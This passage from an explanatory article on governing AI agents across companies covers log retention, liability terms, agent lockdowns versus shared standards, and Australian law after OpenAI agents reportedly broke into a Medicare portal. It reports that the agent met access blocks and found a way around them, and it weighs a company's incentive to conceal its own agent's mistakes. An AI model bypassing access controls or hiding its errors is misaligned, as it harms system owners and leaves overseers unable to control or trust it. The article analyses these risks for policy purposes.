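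The retention period should cover the time it takes to discover an incident as well as to report it. Services Australia could check OpenAI's account against its own logs in September only because it had kept them. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so some organisations may receive warnings about events almost a year old.

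Liability is the hardest term to set, because a company that reports its own agent's mistake may give its partner grounds to claim damages. Suppose the supplier's agent has caused a loss of $50,000, and the others have a 20% chance of discovering this on their own. Reporting it costs the supplier $50,000, but silence has an expected cost of only $10,000. A penalty for concealment would have to exceed $200,000 to make reporting cheaper, since 0.2 × (50,000 + 200,000) = 50,000. If prompt notice halves the supplier's liability, a penalty above $75,000 is enough. The Australian review takes a similar approach at the national level. Its fourth recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny, is that the government explore ways to encourage timely reports, such as protections for companies that disclose incidents.

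Under the clause in the table, the retailer in the television case would also bear the loss because its agent signed the false address, even though the supplier's agent had passed that address on. The companies could divide such losses among everyone whose agent handled the false information, but they would need good provenance records and probably an arbitrator. A fixed rule is cheaper to apply and makes losses easier to insure against, even if it's sometimes unfair.

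### Locking agents down or relying on common standards

The retailer has no such contract with the unknown courier. Reid and colleagues describe two options for open environments. An organisation can give its agent a narrow goal, few tools and tight limits on what it may do, or it can deploy a more capable agent that implements voluntary standards and deals only with agents that meet the same ones. They call the second option *polycentric governance*, because groups of agents form a shared framework as they meet.

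The retailer can impose a lockdown today without anyone's cooperation. If the purchasing agent can spend at most $300 on a new courier and can't open the order record, a dishonest courier can do only limited harm, whatever standards it claims to meet. A lockdown also protects outsiders from the agent. Common standards would have done little for Services Australia, because a model that finds its own way into a server doesn't present credentials. The limits have to be in software, though. OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had met blocks and found a way around them.

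The case for common standards is that a locked-down agent loses much of its usefulness. It may be adequate for a customer service portal, as Reid and colleagues suggest, but it can't arrange an unusual delivery with an unforeseen partner. If every company locks down separately, honest couriers also gain nothing from investing in better security, because nobody can recognise it. With common standards, the retailer could give a verified courier more authority than an unknown one.

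For this course to work, the agents need a way to find peers, check that those peers implement the standards, and communicate over infrastructure they can trust. Reid and colleagues say that the necessary identity registers, reputation systems and tool registries are not yet widely established, and that the arrangement carries new risks. The retailer should therefore restrict its agent tightly for now and relax individual limits as reliable checks become available. For example, it might raise the $300 limit once an insurer can confirm a courier's cover automatically.

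Ko and colleagues would hold back large deployments until basic protections exist. That is sensible where a mistake could spread through many companies before anyone could stop it, and where no company could contain the failure alone. Waiting has drawbacks, because companies learn which protections they need partly from use, and attackers won't wait. But companies can learn much of this from small deployments with low-cost, reversible actions. For example, a retailer could let its agent hire strangers to deliver ten small parcels a week without opening its whole delivery network to them.

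### Official guidance and what is binding

Government advice supports preparation but is mostly general. In June, the Australian Signals Directorate and its intelligence partners warned in the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation. According to Cyber Daily, the agencies' priority actions include replacing or isolating old systems, restricting access, and testing response plans that focus on rapid containment. The Medicare portal was one such old system, and the minister has since asked for its data to move to a newer platform. The Directorate also co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Reid and colleagues recommend for guidance on the safety of single agents.

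Retailers are not obliged to follow any of this advice. The A2A specification and the draft standards for agent logs bind a company only once it adopts them or signs a contract that requires them. CTech reports that OpenAI has acknowledged there is no established standard for what to disclose when a model misbehaves.

Criminal law is binding, but how it applies is uncertain. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Yet in November it was unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any law, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A news story reposted by HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, says outright that the breach broke none, and that federal police had not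 opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Australia also does not yet specifically require AI companies to report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal requirement, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. The rapid review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time, but the review sets no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, with a regulator that could impose financial penalties.

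Even that law may not apply to the companies in the order case. The proposed standards would cover frontier AI companies (those with the most advanced models), and the criminal offence under consideration would cover companies that develop a model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A carrier that runs a booking agent on someone else's model is neither kind of company. Privacy law may require it to report a leak of customers' addresses, but any duty to call the retailer about a false delivery order would probably still have to come from their contract.
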